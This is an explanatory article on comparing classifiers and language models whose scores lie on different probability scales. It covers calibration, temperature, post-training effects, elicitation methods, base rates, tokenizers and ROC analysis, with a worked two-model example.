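# Comparing AI models whose predicted probabilities are on different scales

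## What a predicted probability means, and how two models can differ

Many AI models output a number between 0 and 1 for each case, such as an email checked by a spam filter, a patient assessed by a medical risk model, or a chatbot message checked by a safety classifier. People usually read the number as a probability, so 0.8 means an 80% chance that the email is spam. Two models can distinguish spam from legitimate mail equally well on the same emails even if one outputs numbers twice as large as the other's. Comparing the numbers directly can then easily make the wrong model look better.

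A *score* is the number a model assigns to a case, which may or may not behave like a probability. *Positive* cases have the property the model is meant to detect, such as being spam or having a disease, and *negative* cases lack it. The *base rate* is the share of positive cases in the data. To turn scores into decisions, somebody picks a *threshold* and flags every case that scores at or above it. The *true positive rate* (or recall) is the share of positive cases that are flagged, and the *false positive rate* is the share of negative cases that are flagged.

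*Calibration* is agreement between scores and observed frequencies. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, an essay from ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, explains it with weather forecasts. Over a long run of days, it should rain on 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Calibration therefore applies to groups of cases with the same score rather than to any particular case. *Discrimination* is how well the scores separate positive from negative cases, whatever scale they are on.

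A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. In the essay's example, an image classifier is right half the time, and a second model estimates, for each image, the chance that the classifier got it right. If the second model gives every image 0.5, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which images to double-check. If it instead gives 0.9 to half of the images and 0.7 to the rest, while the classifier is right on 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, it is badly calibrated. Keeping only the images scored above 0.8 would still select the half on which the classifier is more accurate, but the user couldn't rely on the numbers themselves. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy and took the scores at face value would keep all the images, because the scores average 0.8, and would get 50%.

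Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so a *monotone map* (a transformation that never reverses the order of two scores) leaves it unchanged, provided the map does not merge different scores into ties. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. But doctors who relied on the new scores would advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

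### Location, spread and the place of the threshold

Scores are easiest to compare on the *logit* scale, log(p/(1−p)), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto an unbounded line with 0.5 at zero. Two models differ in *location* when one model's scores are all higher than the other's. Subtracting 1 from every logit, for example, changes 0.90 to 0.77, 0.50 to 0.27 and 0.10 to 0.04. They differ in *spread* when one model's scores are closer to the middle, or closer to the ends, than the other's. Doubling every logit changes 0.70 to 0.84 and 0.30 to 0.16 but leaves 0.50 unchanged.

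Van Calster and colleagues call these "height" and "width" and treat them as independent faults, so a model can have both. In an earlier paper, *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that had both. It was built on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The usual check uses logistic regression to relate the outcomes to the logits of the predicted risks. The intercept should be 0 and the slope should be 1. In Innsbruck the intercept was −1.04, so the predicted risks were too high overall, and the slope was 0.63, so they were also too extreme.

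These two numbers do not capture everything, because the relation between score and frequency can bend. *Calibration* itself warns that a good intercept and a good slope do not guarantee a good curve. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* compares five models for deep vein thrombosis, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84. A random forest overestimated the risk in parts of the range and a support vector machine underestimated it, while a neural network was well calibrated throughout. (The two miscalibrated models were also slightly the weaker ones at ranking, so this is not a pure difference of scale.)

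The spread of a model's scores can be extreme. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a study of classifiers that review conversations for harmful content, reports that reasoning models' scores tend to be close to 0 or 1, which leaves few scores in between for a threshold to separate.

Models can also differ in where a fixed threshold falls among their scores. This follows from the scores' location and spread, but it is worth treating separately because it causes most of the problems in practice. A threshold of 0.5 may fall in the middle of one model's scores and above nearly all of another's. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) faced this problem because it combines several separately trained detectors. A shared threshold is fair only if all the detectors pass from "safe" to "malicious" at the same score, and separate training gives no reason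 to expect that.

QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A validation on 2 million British patients, described in a 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, found them almost equal at ranking patients by risk, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20% risk, using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while using Framingham would select 206. A doctor who switched from QRISK2 to Framingham and kept the threshold would treat nearly twice as many men, with almost no change in how well the model ranks them.

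Safety classifiers have the same problem. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested such classifiers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and criticised the habit of using 0.5 as the threshold. It measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that really are positive), and varied the threshold for three models. F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 for ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, and fell at higher thresholds. It hardly changed with the threshold for Gemma-3-it 27B, a general model without special training for the task.

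Tasawong and colleagues' results on Burmese prompts show that a bad result at a single threshold is hard to interpret. OpenAI's moderation service got an F1 of 0 and ShieldGemma 2B got 8.2 out of 100, so both seem unable to detect harmful prompts. But they also computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Random scores would give an area near the base rate of 58.2% (349 harmful prompts out of 600). OpenAI's service got 58.3, so its scores carried almost no information about which prompts were harmful. ShieldGemma got 74.0, so it could separate harmful from safe prompts to a fair degree, but nearly all the harmful prompts scored below the threshold.

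### Two models and 1,000 cases

In an invented example, two models, A and B, score the same 1,000 cases, of which 200 are positive, so the base rate is 0.20. The cases could be messages to a chatbot, with the harmful ones as positives. Each model uses only five different scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Model A: score | Positives | Negatives | Model B: score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
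| 0.70 | 80 | 40 | 0.30 | 110 | 30 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 80 | 0.20 | 45 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 120 | 0.10 | 25 | 120 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 200 | 0.05 | 12 | 220 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 360 | 0.02 | 8 | 360 |
| **Total** | **200** | **800** | **Total** | **200** | **800** |

Mean scores and results at a fixed threshold both depend on a model's scale, so a hurried comparison based on them can make B look worthless. A's mean score is 0.207 and B's is 0.098, so A seems to detect about twice as much. At the customary threshold of 0.5, A flags the 120 cases in its top row, which gives a true positive rate of 40% (80 of 200) and a false positive rate of 5% (40 of 800). B flags nothing because its highest score is 0.30, so its true positive rate is zero. A gets 84% of the cases right. B gets 80% right, the same as calling every case negative.

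A somewhat more careful evaluator might compare each model's mean score on the positives with its mean score on the negatives. These are 0.43 and 0.15 for A, and 0.23 and 0.07 for B. The gap is 0.27 for A and 0.16 for B, so A again looks better. This gap is called the discrimination slope, an unfortunate name because the measure also depends on calibration. Van Calster and colleagues class it as improper, meaning that the correct probabilities do not always get the best expected result. Here A's gap is larger mostly because its scores cover a wider range.

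The verdict also depends on the chosen threshold. If the shared threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.20 and the models stay the same, A flags 400 cases, of which 160 are positives and 240 are false alarms. B flags 255, of which 155 are positives and 100 are false alarms. B catches five fewer positives than A but raises 140 fewer false alarms, a trade that most people would take.

The scores get their meaning from how often the cases at each level turn out to be positive. In A's top row, 80 of the 120 cases are positive, a rate of 0.67.

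| Model A: score | Observed frequency | Model B: score | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A's scores are close to the frequencies all the way down, so A is well calibrated on these cases. B's are about right at the bottom and far too low at the top. A case to which B gives 0.30 is positive 79% of the time, which makes B's 0.30 a stronger warning than A's 0.70. (With real data one would want more cases before leaning on this: for a group of 120, sampling error alone is worth about eight percentage points either way.)

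B differs from A in how it sorts the cases, as well as in the scale of its scores. A monotone map that keeps the five levels distinct would change the scores in the first table but not the counts. But B's top row has 110 positives and 30 negatives, while A's has 80 and 40. The comparison at 0.5 hides this difference in sorting because the difference in scale affects the result so strongly.

### Why a number between 0 and 1 need not be a frequency

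Many classifiers end with the sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(−z)), which converts any real number z into a number between 0 and 1. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, describes a safety classifier that measures how closely a chatbot's response resembles stored patterns of harmful and of safe content, subtracts one similarity from the other, divides the difference by a constant, β, and applies the sigmoid to the result. Na set β to 0.2, which confines the sigmoid's input, or logit, to the range from −10 to 10, so scores can come within 0.0001 of 0 or 1. If Na had set β to 1, the limits would have been −2 and 2, and no response could have scored above about 0.88, however harmful it was. The scores would look like probabilities with either setting, but only labelled cases can show whether responses that score 0.88 are harmful 88% of the time.

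Training can move a model's scores closer to observed frequencies or further from them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of signals inside language models, describes its classifiers' outputs as scores, "not calibrated probabilities", and reports no calibration metric for them. One classifier was trained on extra copies of the rarer class, and another gave that class extra weight. Both practices shift the output scale, and no later step corrected the shift. The paper's results all depend only on the order of the scores, so a strictly increasing transformation would leave them unchanged. For anyone who needs an actual probability, the paper prescribes a separate calibration step with its own validation. That seems the right default for any model whose scores nobody has yet compared with outcomes.

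### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

"Which model is better?" can mean at least three things, and how A and B rank may depend on which one is meant.

The better model may mean the one that *ranks* the cases better. Ranking is what matters to a team that has time to review 100 messages a day and starts with the highest scores. The team uses the scores only to order the messages, so B's low scale doesn't affect its work. A measure for this purpose should depend only on order, as AUROC does.

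Asking which model is better may mean asking which gives more accurate probabilities. A couple who want to know their chance of a live birth after fertility treatment need an accurate probability. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a strong overestimate would give them false hope, however well the model discriminates. Accuracy also matters to anyone who adds up scores to predict the total number of positive cases. Model A's scores add up to about 207 and model B's to about 98, when the true total is 200. For these uses, the measure has to compare the values of the scores with the outcomes. AUROC can't do this because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged.

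Asking which model is better may also mean asking which one leads to better *decisions*, and that depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For ADNEX, doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* (2018), an essay on medical machine learning, objects to arbitrary thresholds such as 0.5 because people who weigh the errors differently need different thresholds, and a ready-made classification assumes that they all weigh them alike. A measure of decisions therefore needs a threshold for each model and a weight for each kind of error. Good ranking and good calibration both help, but Van Calster and colleagues stress that the two together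 do not show that a model is fit to guide decisions about surgery.

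## Why models attach different numbers to the same judgement

In the invented example, model A's highest-scoring messages get 0.70 and model B's get only 0.30, although B's are harmful more often. Gaps like this can come from the formula that turns raw outputs into probabilities, the later stages of training, the way the evaluator obtained the number, the base rate in the training data or, for models that work with text, the units the text is split into. Most of these visibly affect a histogram of the scores. Plotting one per model takes a minute and should come before any comparison, ideally with positive and negative cases in different colours.

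### Softmax and its temperature

A classifier first computes one raw number for each possible answer. The softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw number for answer i, and T is the *temperature*, which is 1 by default. Suppose a safety classifier computes 4 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe". The probability of "unsafe" is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 3. At a given temperature, the probability depends only on the difference between the two raw numbers, which is 3 here. At T = 1, this difference is the logit of the probability. (Engineers also call the raw numbers themselves logits.) Raising T from 1 to 3 divides every logit by three, so with two answers, temperature changes only the spread of the scores.

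Two models can put their probabilities on different scales even if both run at temperature T = 1. If training left one network with logits (the raw numbers that are converted into probabilities) three times as large as another's, its probabilities look like the other's at T = 1/3. This scale factor acts as an implicit temperature that no software setting displays. In a histogram, a low implicit temperature produces two piles at 0 and 1 with little in between. A high one produces a hump around 0.5 or, for the top answer among K options, a pile just above 1/K. A model that really can tell the cases apart also produces two piles, so labelled cases are needed to determine whether the piles reflect that ability or only a low implicit temperature.

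With three or more answers, changing the temperature can also change which questions have the most confident top answers. Suppose one four-option question has raw numbers 2, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 1, 0, −10 and −10. At T = 1 their top answers get probabilities of 0.71 and 0.73, but at T = 0.5 they get 0.95 and 0.88. Each question keeps the same top answer, but the first question now has the more confident one. An evaluator can therefore dismiss a difference as "only temperature" for two-answer scores, but not in general.

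### What post-training does to token probabilities

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. During pretraining on a large body of text, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why this loss should lead to calibrated probabilities. If a model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence on that group would lower its loss, and long training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. Their explanation assumes that training finds them all, which is plausible when the model can predict its own answer before it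 starts writing.

Developers then train the model further to make it useful. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates example answers. In preference tuning, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for good outputs, such as solutions that pass a program's check.

Older evidence suggested that post-training harmed calibration only mildly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations, which suggests that post-training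 had mostly changed how spread out their probabilities were.

A reward for correctness pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose that, on questions of some type, one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that gives the first answer with probability q gets an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, where it is 0.6, while matching the true frequency with q = 0.6 gives only 0.52. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the same holds for whole chains of reasoning, where the best policy puts all its probability on a single output unless the objective also rewards spread-out probabilities. DPO has a similar effect for a different reason. Its objective depends on how much more likely the preferred answer has become relative to the rejected one since the start of tuning, and not on the absolute probability of either.

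Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this stage by stage in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked four published checkpoints of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model 22,267 factual questions. Answers were about three tokens long at every checkpoint. The entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, and the lead is the gap between the top two raw numbers. The last two columns give the share of all questions that the model answered with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

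| Stage | First-token entropy | Lead of top token | Right, at 0.95 or above | Wrong, at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 3.63 | 1.26 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 1.47 | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| + DPO | 2.15 | 1.78 | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| + reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 2.02 | 24.6% | 3.8% |

Post-training raised the share of answers with a predicted probability of 0.95 or higher from 7% to 28%. About 96% of the answers in this range were right before post-training and about 87% after it, so a user who kept 0.95 as the threshold would get roughly three times the error rate.

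Nakkiran and colleagues also found, in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, that nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many of the post-trained ones were overconfident. In one Mistral lineage, calibration stayed fairly close to the pretrained model's after supervised fine-tuning but was much worse in the DPO version.

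Supervised fine-tuning raised confidence in Huang and colleagues' table, but it can also make confidence more accurate. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning cut its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of similar confidence) from 0.163 to 0.034. This result probably differs from Huang and colleagues' because the training data covered the tasks in the test, including judging the model's own answers. Further reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered the error, to 0.135 and 0.117, but mainly because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. The experiment is therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can improve calibration, but weaker evidence that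 training can harm it.

Xie and colleagues also used the scores to decide when a model should look up documents before answering trivia questions. The original model scored 25% of the questions below 0.1 and 31% below 0.9, so only about 6% fell between the two. Moving the threshold for looking up documents from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore hardly change what the system does. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% of the questions fell in that range.

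Whether reinforcement learning makes a model overconfident depends on the reward, so knowing only that a model was trained this way isn't enough to predict its scale. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes training in which the model states a confidence with each answer and receives a reward that depends on both. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a version of this reward as z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model states 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. A model that is right 60% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 0.6.

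### How the evaluator obtains the number

An *elicitation method* is a way of getting a probability from a language model. Different methods can get quite different numbers from the same model for the same judgement.

The most direct method reads the probability of the answer token. The evaluator must then decide whether to renormalise it by dividing by the total probability of the allowed answers. If "unsafe" has 0.30, "safe" has 0.10 and unrelated words share the remaining 0.60, the raw score is 0.30 and the renormalised score is 0.75. Because the leftover share varies from case to case, this choice can change the order of the cases as well as the scale. Xie and colleagues compared how well the two versions separated right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma-3-4B, renormalising raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.538, which is close to guessing, to 0.748. For GLM-4-9B the average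 barely changed (0.791 and 0.792), and results on a few tasks got slightly worse. Raw scores can be recognised in a histogram because they stop well short of 1.

An answer's probability can reflect the model's confidence only if the model sees the options. Kadavath and colleagues point out that without a list, the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" each get a low number however sure the model is of the man. For open-ended answers, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Xie and colleagues did much the same with "Yes" and "No", but their software retrieved only the 20 most likely first tokens, and they set the probability of any other token to zero. If one of the two words misses the top 20, this cut-off makes the score exactly 0 or exactly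 1 and produces a spike at the end of the histogram.

Safety classifiers built on language models usually write "safe" or "unsafe" as their first token, so the user sees a verdict without a score. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of a classifier for Taiwanese prompts, derives a score from the probability p of that token. The score is p if the token is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe".

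This is sound as long as the two words hold nearly all the probability. Otherwise it can reverse the order of two cases. Suppose other words hold 0.15. A message with 0.45 on "unsafe" and 0.40 on "safe" then scores 0.45, while a less suspicious message with 0.40 on "unsafe" and 0.45 on "safe" scores 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Renormalising over the two words gives 0.53 and 0.47, which is the right order. A classifier trained to answer with one of two words should put very little probability on any others, but this is worth checking and easy to check.

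Another method asks the model to state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) justifies this by noting that the probability of a text reflects how likely the model was to write it, so a correct answer in unusual words can have a low probability. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that found stated numbers too high, possibly because models imitate the way people express certainty. Stated numbers also tend to cluster at a few round values.

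The third common method samples several answers and measures how often they agree. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. When pretrained models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small share of the samples, so the models looked underconfident. Post-training can damage the ranking of the cases as well as their scale. Huang and colleagues found that a measure based on the spread of meanings among samples had an AUROC of 0.78 on pretrained models and 0.51, about chance, on post-trained ones. When they resampled the post-trained models' confident errors, 68% repeated the same false name. By contrast, the AUROC of Xie and colleagues' renormalised probabilities barely changed after further reinforcement learning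 (0.806 before, 0.809 after).

The wording around the question matters too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. Huang and colleagues gave post-trained models the same questions with and without the official chat template, the markers that set off the user's turn from the model's. They counted wrong answers at 0.95 or above:

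| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

By the paper's own counts, removing the template eliminates about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. That hardly supports its conclusion that the changed weights explain most of the increase, though some of the increase remains in every case, so the weights do matter. An evaluator who runs one model with its template and another without it therefore introduces a difference of scale into the test.

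Some commercial interfaces do not reveal token probabilities, a limit that Xie and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. The evaluator can then ask the model to state a probability, or ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count the verdicts. With 50 repetitions, the share of "unsafe" verdicts moves in steps of 0.02 and has a standard error of about 0.07 when the true probability is near 0.5. The share is nearly useless for very low probabilities, because a message whose true probability is 0.01 gets no "unsafe" verdict in about 60% of such sets of 50. It's usually better to use the same substitute for both models, even if one reveals its token probabilities, and to report that model's token probabilities separately.

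### A base rate carried over from training

A classifier that saw as many positive as negative cases in training will give scores that fit such a mixture. On data with fewer positives they come out too high, even if the classifier separates the two kinds as well as ever. If positive cases look the same in both datasets, and so do negative ones, Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

correct logit = model's logit + logit(new base rate) − logit(training base rate)

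Going from a base rate of 0.50 to one of 0.20 subtracts 1.39 from every logit. A score of 0.80 should then become 0.50, and a score of 0.50 should become 0.20. The histogram of logits shifts sideways but keeps its shape, which distinguishes a change in base rate from a change in temperature. Model B in the invented example doesn't fit this pattern. Its logits are too low by 2.1 in the top row but by only 0.1 in the bottom row, so the error is mostly in their spread.

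Chu and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on data with 7% unsafe prompts, roughly the rate in real conversations, and another on data with 50%. By the formula, a prompt that the 50% version scores at 0.50 should get 0.07 from the 7% version. On a test set with 20% unsafe prompts, the 7% version flagged fewer of both the safe and the unsafe prompts, as expected. Its false positive rate was 0.002, against 0.009 for the 50% version, and its recall was 0.940, against 0.962. But the base rate may not fully explain these differences, because the test set had only 532 safe prompts, which means one false alarm against five, and the 50% version had about a seventh as many training examples.

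In multiple-choice tests, a model can also be biased towards certain answer letters. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models, the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, which was adapted to Arabic, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. Mariya took the probabilities of the option letters and renormalised them over the valid options. The table shows the temperature that best fits the scores to the outcomes, and a value far above 1 means that the raw scores were far too extreme. The AUROC measures how well the top option's lead separates right answers from wrong ones.

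| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.561 | 0.430 | 0.369 | 0.308 |
| Mean confidence | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.611 | 0.618 |
| Fitted temperature | 8.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| AUROC | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| Share of predictions that are "C" | 25.8% | 24.2% | 49.0% | 59.6% |
| True share of "C" | 21.9% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 23.7% |

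Qwen gave more than 0.99 to 68.9% of the English questions and was right on 65.6% of those. Jais never exceeded 0.99. A rule that accepts only answers above 0.99 would accept two thirds of Qwen's English answers and none of Jais's. Jais looks like the more cautious model, and its raw scores do need less correction. Yet Qwen is more accurate, and its confidence tells right answers from wrong ones better in both languages. (Mariya does not blame the Arabic language for the higher temperatures on the Arabic questions, because the two sets differ in subject, level and number of options.)

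Part of Jais's preference for C, which looks like a wrong prior, came from the elicitation method. Jais often answers Arabic questions with an Arabic letter, so Mariya added the probability of each Arabic letter to that of its Latin counterpart. Counting only Latin letters changed the predicted option for 35% of the Arabic questions and cut the share of C from 59.6% to 28.5%, but accuracy and calibration error hardly changed. A count of the predicted letters reveals this, but a histogram of confidence or the usual summary measures would not have.

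The total probability on valid letters is another useful check. For Jais on Arabic, the total was 0.48 with Latin letters alone and 0.93 with both alphabets. In a trial on 50 English questions, Qwen's total ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 depending on how the prompt ended. An ending with a trailing space gave 0.89.

### Tokens, bytes and the length of the answer

Comparisons of language models often use the probability they give to a fixed text. The usual measure, *perplexity*, is e raised to the average loss per token, with the loss in nats (natural-logarithm units). But models come with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, so "per token" can mean a different amount of text for each model. Suppose two models read the same text of 1,000 bytes:

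| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 2.0 nats | 500 nats | 7.4 | 0.721 |
| Second model | 200 | 2.4 nats | 480 nats | 11.0 | 0.692 |

The first model has the lower perplexity, but the second gives the whole text a higher probability because it uses fewer tokens, which outweighs its higher loss per token. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of bytes makes the two comparable, since the byte count is the same for both. *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates this loss in bits per byte as tokens per byte times the loss per token in nats, divided by ln 2. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) says more generally that token-level perplexity is biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

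Bits per byte is the right unit for comparing how briefly models encode a text, but it does not remove every effect of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure would rate them equally. Their bits per byte equal the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary reduces the tokens per byte but increases the logarithm, and on English web text the product is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differ by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, about thirty times the gap in the table above.

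Fewer bits per byte also don't reliably mean better answers. Schaeffer and Koyejo took models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, and compared bits per byte with scores on four benchmarks. Lower bits per byte is better, so a useful proxy would have a strong negative correlation with the scores, but the correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. For multiple-choice questions, they split the bits for a correct answer into two parts. The first measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the listed options, and the second measures how unlikely it is to choose the correct one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second part, but across 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first. The first part reflects probability left over for unlisted answers, as in the "safe" and "unsafe" example, and renormalising removes it.

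An answer's length also affects its probability. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 3 tokens has probability 0.73 and an answer of 12 tokens has 0.28. Many evaluators therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both. This helps only if all the tokens are alike. In a full sentence, words such as "the" and "official" have many natural alternatives, so their moderate probabilities lower the average even when the model gives the important name a high probability.

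Huang and colleagues found that the share of answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95 fell from 13.8% for a pretrained Mistral model to 0.4% after supervised fine-tuning. The drop came from longer answers, which grew from about 3 tokens to about 11. The model had become more certain, with the entropy of the first token falling from 3.15 to 1.98. Asking both models for the bare name, or reading only the tokens that carry the answer, avoids this effect of answer length.

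### What to record before comparing

For each model, the evaluator should write down:

- the exact version, and whether it is a pretrained or a post-trained one;
- the full prompt, including the chat template and the last character before the answer;
- the elicitation method, with the words that count as each answer, any renormalisation, any top-20 cut-off, and the number and temperature of samples;
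- the average probability that falls on the allowed answers, and how often the model gives each of them;
- the base rate in the training data, if the developer has published it, and the base rate in the test data;
- the tokenizer, the typical length of an answer in tokens, and whether the score is a product or an average;
- the lowest, median and highest score, the share of scores at exactly 0 or 1, and the histogram itself, on the logit scale as well if most scores are near the ends.

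If two records differ in the prompt or the elicitation method, the evaluator can often rerun one model under the other's conditions. Differences that come from training will remain.

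## Comparing how well models rank the same cases

Model A looked better than model B at a threshold of 0.5 because B's scores never exceed 0.30. Comparing the models at every threshold avoids this problem. As the threshold falls from a model's highest score to its lowest, the model flags more cases, and its true and false positive rates both rise to 1. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Each model in the example has five different scores, so each curve runs from the origin through five points.

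| Rows flagged | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 5.0% | 40.0% | 3.8% | 55.0% |
| Top two | 15.0% | 65.0% | 12.5% | 77.5% |
| Top three | 30.0% | 80.0% | 27.5% | 90.0% |
| Top four | 55.0% | 92.5% | 55.0% | 96.0% |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At every step before the last, B catches more positives than A with no more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes this in one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. It equals the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, counting ties as half. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) traces this equality to Bamber and credits Hanley and McNeil with making it widely known.

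The equality also makes the area easy to compute by hand. With 200 positives and 800 negatives, there are 160,000 pairs. Each of the 80 positives in A's top row scores higher than the 760 negatives in lower rows and ties with the 40 in its own. If a tie counts as half, each of these positives contributes 780 pairs.

| Row | A: positives × pairs won by each | B: positives × pairs won by each |
|---|---|---|
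| 1 | 80 × 780 = 62,400 | 110 × 785 = 86,350 |
| 2 | 50 × 720 = 36,000 | 45 × 735 = 33,075 |
| 3 | 30 × 620 = 18,600 | 25 × 640 = 16,000 |
| 4 | 25 × 460 = 11,500 | 12 × 470 = 5,640 |
| 5 | 15 × 180 = 2,700 | 8 × 180 = 1,440 |
| **Total** | **131,200** | **142,505** |

A's AUROC is 131,200/160,000 = 0.820 and B's is 142,505/160,000 = 0.891. The model that flagged nothing at 0.5 is clearly the better ranker.

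Rescaling a model's scores with a strictly increasing function g doesn't change the ROC curve or the area under it. Strictly increasing means that g(x) > g(y) whenever x > y, so a score s reaches the threshold t exactly when g(s) reaches g(t). The threshold g(t) therefore flags the same cases on the new scale as t did on the old one, which gives the same true and false positive rates and so the same point on the curve. If g is not strictly increasing, it can give equal scores to cases that had different ones, and these new ties can change the curve.

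### When the curves cross

B's curve lies entirely above A's, so any sensible measure of ranking will score B higher. In practice, one model's curve rarely lies entirely above another's. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites an older test of several classifiers on ten datasets, where only one dataset had a classifier whose curve was above all the others throughout. Evaluators mostly compare models of similar quality, often successive versions of one model, and Hand points out that similar curves are likely to cross.

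A small fault can make B's curve cross A's. If B's scores were capped at 0.20, its top two rows would get the same score. B's AUROC would drop only from 0.891 to 0.871, still well above A's 0.820, but its strictest threshold would flag 255 cases, with a false positive rate of 12.5%. A team that can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 5% couldn't use this version of B to flag any cases, but could use A to catch 40% of the positives.

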